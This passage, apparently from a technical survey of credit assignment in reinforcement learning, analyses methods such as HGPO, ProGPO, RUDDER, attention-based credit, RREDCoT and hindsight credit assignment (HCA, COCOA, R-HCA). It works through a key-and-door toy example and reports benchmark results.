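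The experiments used ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks such as heating food or putting an object in its place, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The agent receives a reward of 10 for success, 0 for failure and −0.1 for an invalid action, and makes eight attempts at each task. In ALFWorld, 97% of steps shared their current state with at least one other step. About half also shared the two preceding states, and 19% shared the four preceding ones. In WebShop, the figures were 90%, 40% and 9%. He and colleagues also tried training on Oracle steps alone, which failed.

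### HGPO's results

He and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight language model. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs. "New tasks" are ALFWorld tasks of the same types as in training, but set in rooms the agent has not seen.

| Model and history in prompt | ALFWorld, GiGPO | ALFWorld, HGPO | New tasks, GiGPO | New tasks, HGPO | WebShop, GiGPO | WebShop, HGPO |
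|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, two steps | 90.2 | 92.8 | 84.8 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 71.5 |
| 1.5B, four steps | 93.3 | 94.9 | 91.5 | 92.1 | 73.2 | 78.1 |
| 7B, two steps | 93.3 | 95.4 | 92.2 | 92.1 | 77.6 | 78.5 |
| 7B, four steps | 95.6 | 96.0 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 77.8 | 79.3 |

With the smaller model, GRPO scored 72.8% on ALFWorld and 56.8% on WebShop, so most of the improvement came from comparing steps, and matching on history added a little more. History matching helped the smaller model more than the larger one. He et al. suggest that this is because the smaller model takes longer and more redundant routes, which leave more room for histories to differ. The method takes about half a second in a training iteration of nearly five minutes.

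Giving the agent a longer memory helped about as much as better grouping. With the smaller model, GiGPO with four steps of history in the prompt beat HGPO with two on all three measures. GiGPO doesn't use that history to form groups, so its gain must come from the agent having more information when it acts.

The tests of HGPO's individual parts are less clear than its main results. On WebShop with two steps of history, the smaller model reached 71.5% with the full method, 73.2% with same-state groups alone and 76.8% when GRPO's advantage was added to the full method. With four steps, the full method did best, at 78.1%, against 74.7% and 73.5% for the other two. The best α also changed with history length. Equal weights beat α = 1 with two steps, 74.0% to 71.5%, but lost with four, 73.8% to 78.1%. Standard deviations across the three runs were between 1.5 and 4.2 points, so several of these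 differences could be due to chance.

With an older version of the training software, GiGPO with two steps of history scored 85.4% on ALFWorld instead of 90.2%, a bigger change than any of HGPO's gains on the familiar ALFWorld tasks in the table. HGPO was ahead or level in that version as well. Fan and Liu (2026) ran the methods themselves in *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, HGPO scored 87.8% to GiGPO's 85.5% on ALFWorld, but 65.6% to GiGPO's 67.6% on WebShop. With a 3-billion-parameter model, HGPO was behind on ALFWorld too, at 89.1% to 93.0%. Comparing steps beat comparing whole attempts in both sets of runs, but matching on history did not give a consistent advantage.

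### HGPO's bias and variance proposition

He and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. Let *bₖ* and *vₖ* be the bias and variance of the advantage from the *k*-th group. They assume that bias never increases and variance never decreases as *k* grows, and that advantages from different groups are uncorrelated. The bias of the weighted average is then Σ*wₖbₖ*, which lies between *b_M* and *b₀*. The variance is

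$$\text{Var}[A^H] = \sum_{k=0}^{M} w_k^2\, v_k$$

which lies between *v₀*/(*M* + 1) and *v_M*. If this held, averaging several groups could give less noise than any one of them.

The groups are correlated because they are nested. Each one contains the step in question and compares the same return, *R*, with a different average. With large groups, the three advantages at the door after K are *R* − 0.5, *R* − 0.5 and *R* − 0.9. Each has a variance of 0.09, and they are perfectly correlated. The proposition's formula, which assumes no correlation, gives (1 + 4 + 9)/36 × 0.09 = 0.035 for the variance of the weighted average, but the true variance is still 0.09. The upper limit *v_M* still holds because it doesn't depend on the correlation, but averaging no longer reduces the noise.

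The assumption that the advantage has a higher variance in smaller groups can also fail. With four attempts that took the key and four that left it, the K-C-D group has four members and the same-state group has eight. The advantage after K has a variance of 0.068 in the smaller group and 0.079 in the larger one, because each return is included in the average it is compared with. This pulls the advantage towards zero, more strongly in a small group. Leaving a step's own return out of the average would restore the assumed order, with variances of 0.12 in the smaller group and 0.10 in the larger one.

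Bias can also grow before it shrinks as groups match on more of the history. Suppose that in the corridor, the player picks up oil for the lock half the time, and wins with probability 0.9 with both key and oil, 0.5 with one of them and 0.1 with neither. For a player with the key but no oil, the two effects cancel out, and the chance of winning is 0.5. This equals the average over everyone at the door, so the same-state group has no bias. Players without oil win 0.3 of the time on average, so a group that matches on the corridor alone is wrong by +0.2. Matching on the first choice too brings the bias back to 0. HGPO would give this player about +0.07, while GiGPO's same-state group gives the correct 0.

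The paper is also inconsistent about GRPO's advantage. It states in the proposition that this advantage has the highest variance of all, but it attributes the advantage's poor results to high bias and low variance when discussing the experiments. The case for HGPO therefore depends on its experiments.

### ProGPO and other ways to fill small groups

Close matching gives many steps no learning signal, either because no other step matches or because all the matching steps ended with the same result. Fan and Liu found that during training, 33.7% of steps in WebShop and 44.5% in ALFWorld got an advantage of zero from comparisons with other steps.

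Their method, ProGPO, keeps HGPO's nested comparisons and adds *transition credit*, the change in estimated value from one step to the next:

$$A_t^{\text{trans}} = \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t)$$

A step can earn this credit even if no other attempt did the same thing, as long as other attempts passed through the states before and after it. The credit equals a shaping reward whose potential is the chance of winning, except that this chance is estimated from the current batch of attempts. ProGPO credits each action with its own change in value, without adding later changes, so the shaping theorem's guarantee doesn't hold if the estimates are wrong.

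To estimate the value of a state, ProGPO takes a weighted average of the returns of groups that match on different lengths of history. Each group's weight is its number of members divided by the sum of the variance of their returns and 0.001, which prevents division by zero. If even the group that matches on the current state alone has few members, the method also uses returns from states with similar representations in the language model.

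This weighting accounts for noise but not for groups that mix attempts with different histories. In the corridor after K, the eight attempts in the same-state group average 0.5 with a variance of 0.25, so their weight is about 32. The four that took the key average 0.9 with a variance of 0.09, so their weight is about 44. The combined estimate is 0.73, but the true value is 0.9. Taking the key still gets the correct +0.4, but walking into the corridor then gets −0.17. Small groups can also get too much weight. Two attempts that both happened to win have no variance, so their weight is 2/0.001 = 2,000 and they dominate the estimate.

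Transition credit cut the share of steps without a signal by 11.4 percentage points in both environments, to 22.3% in WebShop and 33.1% in ALFWorld. In Fan and Liu's own runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, ProGPO's success rate was 90.1% on ALFWorld and 71.5% on WebShop, compared with 87.8% and 67.6% for the best alternatives. The quality of the value estimates mattered a great deal. On ALFWorld's training tasks, transition credit gave 87.5% success with plain estimates and 96.9% with both the weighting and the borrowed returns added. Fan and Liu caution that the credit measures progress, not causal effect, since a value estimate can also rise by chance or because the agent represents the state poorly.

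Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization*, drop exact matching. Their method, ProxMO, compares each step with the same-numbered step of every other attempt and weights each comparison by how similar the two states' texts are, so every step has a comparison. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, ProxMO reached 90.6% on ALFWorld and 67.1% on WebShop, against 85.2% and 62.3% for GiGPO.

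Weighting by similarity can mislead when two texts are almost identical but differ in the one word that matters. The weight falls by a factor of *e* for every 0.1 of lost similarity. Suppose a sign on the door shows whether the player has the key, and the two versions of the text have a similarity of 0.95. Players without the key then count 61% as much as those with it, the average after K is 0.60, and opening the door gets +0.30 instead of the 0 that exact matching would have given.

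### Choosing k

The window must be long enough to include the event that matters, but every extra state makes matches rarer. Suppose the corridor has ten cells, the player walks along the left or right wall in each cell, and the agent makes eight attempts.

| Preceding states matched at the door | Chance that another attempt matches | Average credit after K if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | +0.4 |
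| 2 | 87% | +0.4 |
| 4 | 36% | +0.4 |
| 11 | 0.3% | 0 |

Matching on two or four states reduces the usable data without any benefit, because it compares players by which walls they chose. The first window that includes the key almost never has a match. HGPO can't avoid this by averaging over several values of *k*, since every group with enough members is mixed in the same way.

If the current state contains everything relevant, *k* = 0 is the right choice, and longer windows lose useful comparisons. The agent that went round in circles entered the room from different places at steps 3 and 9. Matching on even one preceding state would have separated the two visits and hidden the wasted loop.

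A better match would depend on what happened, not how long ago. Grouping attempts by the state of a reward machine, for example, would leave about four in each group at the door however long the corridor was, but someone has to supply or learn the machine. A related problem arises for agents that keep a written summary of the past instead of a list of recent steps. Two such summaries are rarely identical, so *k*-step windows no longer apply. He et al. raise this problem and suggest grouping by how similar the summaries are, which would need a similarity measure that accounts for the key.

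## Dividing the final result among the steps of an episode

Instead of comparing attempts with one another, a program can take the result of a single episode and divide it among the steps. *Reward redistribution* replaces an episode's rewards, *rₜ*, with new ones, *r̃ₜ*, that may arrive at different steps but have the same total:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \tilde r_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t$$

In the lost chess game, giving −1 to the nineteenth move and 0 to all the others is a redistribution. So is Minsky's even split, which gives every move −1/40. The condition rules out extra rewards like the bicycle agent's bonus, but it doesn't determine which split to use.

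If redistribution leaves every episode's total reward unchanged, it also leaves every policy's expected return unchanged, because that return is an average over episodes. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, even if the reward for a good decision now arrives immediately. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) calls two tasks *return-equivalent* if every policy has the same expected return in both, and *strictly* return-equivalent if every episode does too.

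This argument requires γ = 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward that moves 200 steps earlier counts about 7.5 times as much, which can change the best policy, possibly for the better. In the earlier example with a coin and a door 200 steps away, discounting hid the benefit of taking the key. An agent that received this benefit when choosing would take the key.

### How RUDDER works

RUDDER trains a recurrent network, an LSTM, on complete episodes. The network goes through an episode step by step and predicts the return of the whole episode at each one. The program then pays each step the change in the prediction:

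$$\tilde r_t = g(h_t) - g(h_{t-1})$$

Here *hₜ* is the history up to and including the action at step *t*, and *g* is the network's prediction. These rewards add up to the last prediction, because all the earlier ones cancel. The program then adds the difference between the actual return and the last prediction at the end, so the total equals the actual return however inaccurate the network is. The agent trains on the new rewards and plays more episodes. The network then trains on those episodes, training more on the ones it predicted worst.

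In the key-and-door game, an accurate network predicts 0.5 before the choice, 0.9 after K and 0.1 after N. Its prediction stays the same in the corridor and at the door, so choosing K gets +0.4, choosing N gets −0.4, and the later steps get 0. The final correction brings the total, including the 0.5 that the program adds at the start, to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution *optimal* if the expected sum of later rewards is zero after every step. They prove that this happens exactly when the average reward at each step is the difference between consecutive action-values in the original task:

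$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_t, a_t] = Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - Q^\pi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

This reward depends on the previous state and action as well as the current ones, so it is non-Markovian. It is also optimal only for the policy π, so the network has to keep learning as the agent improves.

Apart from the 0.5 at the start, RUDDER gives the same rewards in the key-and-door game as potential-based shaping did when the potential was the chance of winning. Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that shaping cannot be optimal in their sense, because it keeps the original reward at the end. Their argument holds if the potential depends only on a state that omits the key. If the potential depends on the history and drops to zero at the end, the drop cancels the expected final reward. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) combines the two ideas to train a conversational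 agent. Each turn earns the change in a potential, and the last turn earns the result minus the credit already assigned.

### Delay and one-step learning

With an optimal redistribution, the agent can compare actions by averaging the reward that immediately follows each one. One-step temporal-difference learning passes the result back one state at a time, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues claim that the number of updates it needs grows exponentially with the delay.

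In the key-and-door game with the key recorded in every state, the number of times the agent has to take the key depends on the step size. With a fixed step size of 0.1, the agent had to take the key about 1,000 times when the result came 100 steps later. With a delay of 200 steps, it would have to do so about 2,000 times, so the number grows only in proportion to the delay. But if the step size shrinks so that each estimate is the average of all its past targets, every extra step of delay multiplies the number by about 2.7.

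RUDDER's network still has to connect the key with a distant result. This is now an ordinary prediction problem, with a known return for every stored episode, but Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences. In their Atari experiments, they cut episodes into 500-frame chunks.

### RUDDER's experiments

Arjona-Medina and colleagues first compared RUDDER with other methods on three small tasks, counting the episodes each method needed to reach 90% of the best expected return. In one task, the agent makes 20 moves on a grid. Starting with up and then right loses 50 points immediately but earns 150 at the end, while any other start earns 50 points immediately and nothing later. RUDDER learned this task significantly faster than eligibility traces and three kinds of reward shaping, even though the shaping potentials came from RUDDER's own redistribution.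 It was also significantly faster than the alternatives on the other two tasks.

The results on 52 Atari games were less clear. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, and compared it with PPO alone. RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and had the higher final score on 29. If the two methods were equally good, RUDDER would score higher on 29 or more games about a quarter of the time. The gains were much larger on four games that the researchers selected for their delayed rewards. In *Bowling*, where the reward comes about 200 frames after the first action that affects it, RUDDER averaged 192 points and PPO alone averaged 56. In *Seaquest*, the scores were 4,770 and 1,616. All these figures come from three runs per game.

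Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, reran RUDDER on a watch-repair task in which one decision determines the return 50 steps later. RUDDER needed an average of 3,327 episodes over 20 runs. A rival method, which uses statistical tests to find the parts of the state that the agent's actions control, needed an average of 1,532, or about 1,205 if one run of 7,757 episodes is excluded. The task suits the rival method because it has only two actions and the agent can see the whole state. Selvakumar describes RUDDER's redistribution as a learned, statistical approximation of causal structure.

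### When the predictor relies on the wrong clue

Suppose a sign on the door shows whether the player has the key. A network can predict the result well from the sign alone, without learning anything about the key. Its prediction then stays at 0.5 until the player reaches the door, where it changes to 0.9 or 0.1, so the door receives the credit and the earlier choice receives none.

The way the network is trained affects how likely it is to ignore the key. A network that uses only the sign has a mean squared error of 0.09 at the door, the same as one that uses the key, so training on the last prediction alone can't favour the better network. Training on every prediction also counts the error after the choice, which is 0.25 for the network that ignores the key and 0.09 for the one that uses it. Selvakumar's version of RUDDER trains on both the error of the last prediction and the error across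 all predictions.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this problem *explaining away*, because a later state accounts for the result and the earlier action gets no credit. To avoid it, they feed the network the changes between consecutive states instead of the states. This works for a key icon that stays on the screen, because the icon changes only when the player picks up the key, but it doesn't work for a sign that first appears at the door, since its appearance is also a change. In the Atari experiments, the network received the current frame as well as the changes.

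The network can also rely on something that merely accompanies success. In the recorded episodes described earlier, players with the key tended to walk along the left wall, so players on the left won 74% of the time. The table divides the credit for one win, in which the player took the key and walked on the left.

| Basis of the division | Start | Taking the key | Left wall | Door | Final correction | Total |
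|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 0.5 | +0.4 | 0 | 0 | +0.1 | 1 |
| Sign on the door | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.4 | +0.1 | 1 |
| Wall | 0.5 | 0 | +0.24 | 0 | +0.26 | 1 |
| Equal division | 0 | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.33 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that credits each decision with all the rewards that follow it can learn from any of these rows. If such an agent chooses its wall at random, it wins half the time on the left. It receives 0.24 for the wall and then an average correction of 0.5 − 0.74 = −0.24, which cancels the false credit. An agent that counts only immediate rewards learns to walk on the left, or learns nothing about the key if the network relies on the sign.

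As with shaping, a correct total protects only agents that add up later rewards, and they gain the least speed from the redistribution.

### Equal division and randomized return decomposition

Equal division needs no model. A version from 2020 called IRCR gives each state-action pair the average return of all the stored episodes that contain it. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, analyse this rule with the average divided by the number of steps, *T*:

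$$\hat R(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{T} \,\middle|\, (s,a) \in \tau\right]$$

where *R*(τ) is the return of episode τ. In the three-step game, taking the key earns 0.9/3 = 0.3, leaving it earns 0.03, and the corridor and the door earn 0.17 each. Taking the key is still better, but the gap between K and N has fallen from 0.8 to 0.27. Averaging over episodes also means that the totals no longer match. An episode with the key now has a total of 0.63 instead of its average return of 0.9.

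Least-squares return decomposition looks for rewards whose sum predicts the return. It minimizes

$$\Big(R(\tau) - \sum_{t} \hat R(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2$$

averaged over the stored episodes. This restores the gap of 0.8, but many solutions fit equally well. The reward for K could be 0.9 with nothing for the corridor and the door, or 0.3 with 0.3 for each of them. Ren and colleagues call the problem ill-posed, since there are far fewer returns than steps.

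Adding up the rewards of every step also takes a lot of computation in long episodes. *Randomized return decomposition* samples *K* of the *T* steps at random and multiplies the sum of their rewards by *T*/*K* to predict the return. This provably amounts to using the least-squares loss plus a penalty on how much the rewards vary within an episode. With *K* = 1 the method divides the return equally among the steps, and with *K* = *T* the penalty disappears.

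The penalty shrinks the credit for a single decisive step. In a key-and-door game with *T* steps and no other choices, the gap between K and N becomes 0.8 × *K*/*T*, which is 0.05 with the paper's settings of *K* = 64 and *T* = 1,000. A return that builds up evenly over the episode doesn't shrink, because equal rewards incur no penalty.

Ren and colleagues tested their method on tasks of that more even kind, using simulated walking and running robots. These robots normally receive a reward at every step, but in the experiments they received only the total, at the end of the episode. Across 30 runs per task, the method generally learned faster and reached better policies than RUDDER and IRCR. It also beat a version without the penalty in most tasks. Values of *K* above 64 helped noticeably only in HalfCheetah, which has the longest episodes.

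All these rules assume that the return is roughly a sum of separate contributions. This assumption fails in the task where the player passes two hooks and must take exactly one key. If the agent tries all four combinations equally often, each choice is followed by success half the time. The best least-squares fit of such a sum then predicts 0.5 for every episode and gives no choice any credit. RUDDER's network can handle this case because its prediction depends on the history. The prediction stays at 0.5 after the first hook and moves to 1 or 0 after the second.

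### Attention Based Credit

Companies often train language models on a score for the complete answer. The score comes from a *reward model*, a second network that has learned from people's comparisons of answers. Each *token*, a word or part of a word, is an action, so the score arrives after hundreds of actions. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it using the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the network's final representation of the answer. Token *t* receives

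$$\tilde r_t = \alpha_t\, r_C$$

where *r_C* is the score, *αₜ* is the token's weight in the last layer, and the weights of the generated tokens add up to 1. The reward model computes these weights anyway, so Attention Based Credit costs almost nothing extra.

| Average reward during training | Attention Based Credit | Score at the end | Equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 8.32 | 7.21 | 6.60 |
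| Summaries | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| Dialogue | 6.55 | 5.78 | 6.44 |

In dialogue, dividing the score equally among the steps produced most of the gain, so the attention weights added little to the benefit of more frequent rewards. For film reviews, equal division did worse than a single score at the end, and attention did better than both. The differences for summaries were within the margin of error. In 69% of comparisons, an automatic judge preferred the attention-trained model's dialogue answers to those of the model trained on the final score.

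Chan and colleagues justify the method with the shaping theorem, but their potential includes the score of the finished answer, which depends on tokens the model has not yet written. Their potential also equals the full score at the end of the episode, where the theorem requires zero. The ranking of answers instead stays the same because each answer's shares add up to its original score.

All the shares also have the same sign. Suppose a loss in the key-and-door game scores −1 and the attention weight on taking the key is 0.8. A player who takes the key but loses through bad luck receives −0.8 for the right decision, where RUDDER would give a positive reward. The error averages out over many episodes, but each episode gives a noisier signal. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't separate the good and bad parts of one answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes RED,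 which instead estimates each token's contribution using linear regression on the reward model's internal representations.

Using attention to assign credit can also change the objective if the total reward isn't kept fixed. A method described on the blog EFavDB copies late rewards to the steps that a classifier's attention picks out and leaves the originals in place. It helped an agent learn to fetch a key that raised a later reward from 5 points to 20. If the attention had picked out steps at the left wall instead, the copies would have made walking there more rewarding, and so changed the objective.

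### RREDCoT

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, apply RUDDER's principle to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. Sepp Hochreiter worked on both methods. RREDCoT needs no LSTM, because the language model makes the predictions itself. The program cuts the reasoning into segments and measures how much each one changes the probability that the model gives to a reference answer, *y\**, and a reference solution, *u\**:

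$$\sigma_t \propto \Delta P(y^*) + \Delta P(u^*)$$

It then multiplies each segment's update by its share, *σₜ*.

After 500 training steps on a 4-billion-parameter model, RREDCoT scored 90.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 85.0% for GRPO and 69.2% for the model before training. RREDCoT also scored higher than GRPO on the MATH500 problem set (82.3% to 80.4%), but slightly lower on the 2025 AIME (58.3% to 60.0%). It used 1.5 to 2 times as much computation for the same number of steps, so GRPO might have closed some of the gap with equal computation.

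Ielanskyi and colleagues state that the optimal policy doesn't change as long as the shares add up to 1. That would be true if each segment also received credit for the rewards after it, but the formula multiplies each segment only by its own share. In the key-and-door game, the agent never learns to take the key if the choice gets a share of 0 and the door gets 1, even though these shares add up to 1. In the main experiment, the program also divides the shares by the sum of their absolute values. Changes of +0.6 and −0.2 then become +0.75 and −0.25, which add up to only 0.5.

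The method also needs a reference solution. If the model is working toward a different valid solution, a useful segment can lower the probability of the reference and receive negative credit. Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates could be meaningless when a problem has several very different solutions, though they expect this to be rare in mathematics.

### Predicting a result and explaining it

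A good predictor can use anything that goes along with the result, whereas an explanation should pick out what produced it. Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, ask a language model for explanations directly. It reads the episode, names the earlier events that plausibly contributed to each outcome, and gives each event *c* a weight *w_c*. The program then divides the reward *m* among them:

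$$m_c = m\,\frac{w_c}{\sum_{c'} w_{c'}}$$

Repeating the division can pass each event's share on to whatever explains that event. In the key-and-door game, when the agent uses the key to win, a sensible explanation moves the whole reward to taking the key, and when the agent loses, there is no reward to move.

Corcoll and colleagues tested this on Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials to make tools, with all rewards withheld until the end of the episode. PPO alone hardly learned. With episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the new method received about twice as much reward as LaRe, a 2025 method that also uses a language model but learns from experience how to turn its output into rewards. The explainer, Claude Sonnet 4.5, already has knowledge of how such games work, which PPO has to learn by trial and error, so the comparison with PPO doesn't isolate the effect of redistribution.

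The worked examples show that credit can be divided in very different ways and still add up to the correct total. In three Crafter episodes, the final reward was 4.00, with 0.5 for wood, 1.5 for a wooden sword and 2.0 for stone. The first round of explanation credited only those three achievements. The second passed credit to the actions that had made them possible, including placing a table and making a pickaxe, which had previously received none. Wood then had the largest share, about 1.6 to 1.8, but the total was still 4.00. An explanation that attributed a lucky win to leaving the key would also have the correct total.

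Checking the division requires independent knowledge of what caused the result. In WordCraft, a game about combining items, the recipes are known, so Corcoll and colleagues could replace the language model with a program that cites the true recipes. On the harder tasks, the language model's explanations led to almost the same score as the program's, which suggests that the model had mostly credited the right steps. They had no such check for KuaiRand, a set of video recommendation logs, because nobody knows which videos brought a user back. They instead tried six prompts with different criteria for a good explanation. With the most successful prompt, the recommender became 1.99 percentage points better at distinguishing videos that users engaged with from those they skipped, but the videos it ranked highest hardly changed.

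## Testing whether a decision changed the result

A program can check a division of credit by changing one decision and seeing whether the result changes. *Counterfactual credit* is the difference between the result after the chosen action, *a*, and the result after a stated alternative, *a'*. Chance affects both results, so the comparison is between averages, and the agent follows the same policy after either action:

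$$C(s;\, a, a') = Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a')$$

In the key-and-door game, taking the key has a credit of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 compared with leaving it. If the alternative is whatever the policy usually does, the credit is the advantage, 0.4. Both figures are correct, so a credit is hard to interpret without knowing the alternative.

The credit for a decision also depends on the policy the agent follows afterward. Suppose an agent that has the key fails to use it half the time, and wins with probability 0.1 in those cases. Taking the key then raises the chance of winning only from 0.1 to 0.5, so its credit relative to leaving the key is 0.4 instead of 0.8. This credit will rise as the agent learns to use the key.

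Replaying every decision both ways takes many extra games, and many tasks can't be reset to an earlier moment. Hindsight methods instead estimate the same difference from ordinary episodes.

### Hindsight Credit Assignment

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the result and ask how likely it is that the agent had taken a given action. The *hindsight probability* *h*(*a* | *s*, *z*) is the probability that the agent took action *a* in state *s*, given that the return turned out to be *z*. If the action has no effect on the return, knowing the return doesn't change this probability, and *h* equals the policy's own probability π. In general, Bayes' rule gives

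$$\frac{h(a \mid s,z)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(z \mid s,a)}{P(z \mid s)}$$

The value of the state is the average of *z* over all episodes from *s*. Bayes' rule turns this into an average over only those episodes in which the agent took *a*:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_z z\,P(z \mid s) = \sum_z z\,P(z \mid s,a)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s,z)}$$

The action-value is the same sum without the ratio. Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage:

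$$A^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s,Z)}\right) Z \,\middle|\, s,a\right]$$

In the key-and-door game, 45% of episodes are wins with the key and 5% are wins without it. The hindsight probability of K is therefore 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 after a win, and by the same reasoning 0.1 after a loss.

| Episode | Share of episodes | Hindsight probability of the choice made | Credit |
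|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the key, wins | 45% | 0.9 | (1 − 0.5/0.9) × 1 = +0.44 |
| Takes the key, loses | 5% | 0.1 | 0 |
| Leaves the key, wins | 5% | 0.1 | (1 − 0.5/0.1) × 1 = −4 |
| Leaves the key, loses | 45% | 0.9 | 0 |

The credit averages 0.9 × 0.44 = +0.4 for K and 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4 for N, which are the true advantages. A lucky win without the key counts heavily against leaving the key behind, whereas the plain policy gradient would make that choice more likely.

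That rare −4 raises the variance of the update for the key to 0.18, about twice the variance with the raw return. But the irrelevant choices of wall add no noise. The hindsight probability of walking on the left is 0.5 after either a win or a loss, so these choices get exactly zero credit in every episode. The agent needs five episodes by the test used in earlier tables, however long the corridor is.

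The agent has to learn *h*, an ordinary classification problem in which it predicts the action from the state and the return. This gets hard when unrelated rewards make the return noisy. One of Harutyunyan and colleagues' tests resembles the key-and-door game. An early choice decides which of two final states the agent reaches, and the states in between all look alike and give random rewards. Over 100 runs, conditioning on the return did about as well as an ordinary policy gradient, because the model first had to learn the distribution of the noise.

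A second version conditions on a later state instead. It weights each reward by *h*/π for the state where the reward arrived, and can update every action from one episode, including actions the agent didn't take. This version performed best under the noise, because the final state showed which early choice the agent had made. It fails if the relevant state is hidden. For example, at a door that looks the same with and without the key, the hindsight probability of K is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.

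### Actions that cannot produce one of the results

The derivation divides by *P*(*z* | *s*, *a*), so it holds only if every return possible from the state is still possible after the action. Harutyunyan and colleagues state this as a condition of their theorem. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, point out that many ordinary tasks violate it. In their example, one action always earns 1 and the other always earns −2, and the policy chooses them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The state is worth 0, so the true advantages are +1 and −2, but the formula gives +1/3 and −4/3. For the action that earns 1, the sum leaves out the return of −2, which makes the state appear to be worth 2/3.

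The better action still gets the higher credit there, but the bias can stop an agent from learning. Suppose taking the key always earns 3 and leaving it always earns 1, and the agent takes it with probability *p*. The return reveals the choice, so *h* is 1 for whichever action the agent took. The formula gives 3(1 − *p*) for taking the key and *p* for leaving it, and the average update is proportional to

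$$p(1-p)\,\big[3(1-p) - p\big]$$

This is zero at *p* = 0.75. Above that value, the update makes the agent less likely to take the key, so the agent settles on taking it three times in four. More episodes won't help, because the hindsight probabilities are already exact.

### Why COCOA conditions on rewards

Conditioning on states also has a weakness, because an agent needs detailed states to act well, but that detail makes almost any action look necessary for reaching the exact state that followed. If the final state records every wall the player walked along, the hindsight probability at each choice is 1 for the wall the player chose and 0 for the other, so after a win all the choices appear to have contributed. Meulemans and colleagues proved that when each sequence of actions leads to a different state, the state-conditioned estimate is identical to the plain policy gradient.

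Their method, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA, 2023), conditions on the reward instead. For a reward *r'*, the contribution of an action is

$$w(s,a,r') = \frac{h(a \mid s,r')}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1$$

A positive value means the action makes the reward more likely than the policy's usual choice does. In the key-and-door game, the contribution to a reward of 1 is 0.9/0.5 − 1 = +0.8 for K, −0.8 for N and 0 for either wall. The method multiplies each later reward by each available action's contribution, so a win moves the policy towards taking the key by the same amount whether or not the agent took it.

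The table compares the number of episodes the agent must average over, assuming exact hindsight probabilities.

| Irrelevant choices | Return minus 0.5 | Hindsight from the return | Hindsight from a fully detailed final state | COCOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 17 | 5 | 34 | 1 |
| 40 | 64 | 5 | 128 | 1 |
| 100 | 157 | 5 | 315 | 1 |

Meulemans and colleagues tested COCOA on a task where 100 steps separated a key from a door, with randomly varying apple rewards along the way. With exact contributions, COCOA learned the task almost at once, while both earlier hindsight methods did barely better than the plain policy gradient. The state recorded whether the agent had the key, so the state-conditioned method credited or blamed the key for every apple. COCOA also learned faster than the alternatives when neural networks estimated the contributions.

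Rewards can carry too little or too much information. When the treasure had the same value as one kind of apple, COCOA's performance dropped noticeably, because the reward value no longer identified which object it came from. A version that conditioned on learned features of the rewarding object avoided this problem. If every state has a slightly different reward, conditioning on rewards has the same fault as conditioning on states.

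### Noise in immediate rewards

COCOA uses hindsight only for rewards that come after the next step. Like the plain policy gradient, it gives an action full credit for the reward that immediately follows it. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) found that this makes the estimate very noisy when immediate rewards are random. Suppose each corridor step gives +2 or −2 at random, whichever wall the player chooses. COCOA multiplies each random reward by the direction term for the wall, which adds a variance of 1 per step. With 40 steps, the agent needs about 1,000 episodes instead of one.

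Their revision, R-HCA, applies the hindsight ratio to the immediate reward as well:

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{a} \nabla_\theta \pi(a \mid s_t) \sum_{k \ge 0} \frac{h_k(a \mid s_t, r_{t+k})}{\pi(a \mid s_t)}\,\gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The sum over *k* now starts at 0 rather than 1. A random reward of 2 gives no information about the wall, so the ratio is 1 for both walls, and their gradients cancel. In the example, the agent again needs one episode.

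Ramesh and colleagues proved that, given exact hindsight probabilities, R-HCA is never noisier than COCOA in one-step tasks or in tasks whose only reward comes at the end. In other tasks it can be noisier, because the noise in an immediate reward sometimes offsets noise in later ones. They also suggest that the flaw had been easy to miss because COCOA's own key-and-door test had no random reward at the step where the agent picks up the key.

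Experiments show when hindsight is worth using. In one, the agent moves a paddle to catch a piece of fruit that falls for 39 steps, but the paddle freezes after the first *L* steps. Every step before the last gives a random reward of +κ or −κ.

| Setting | R-HCA | Actor-critic with λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
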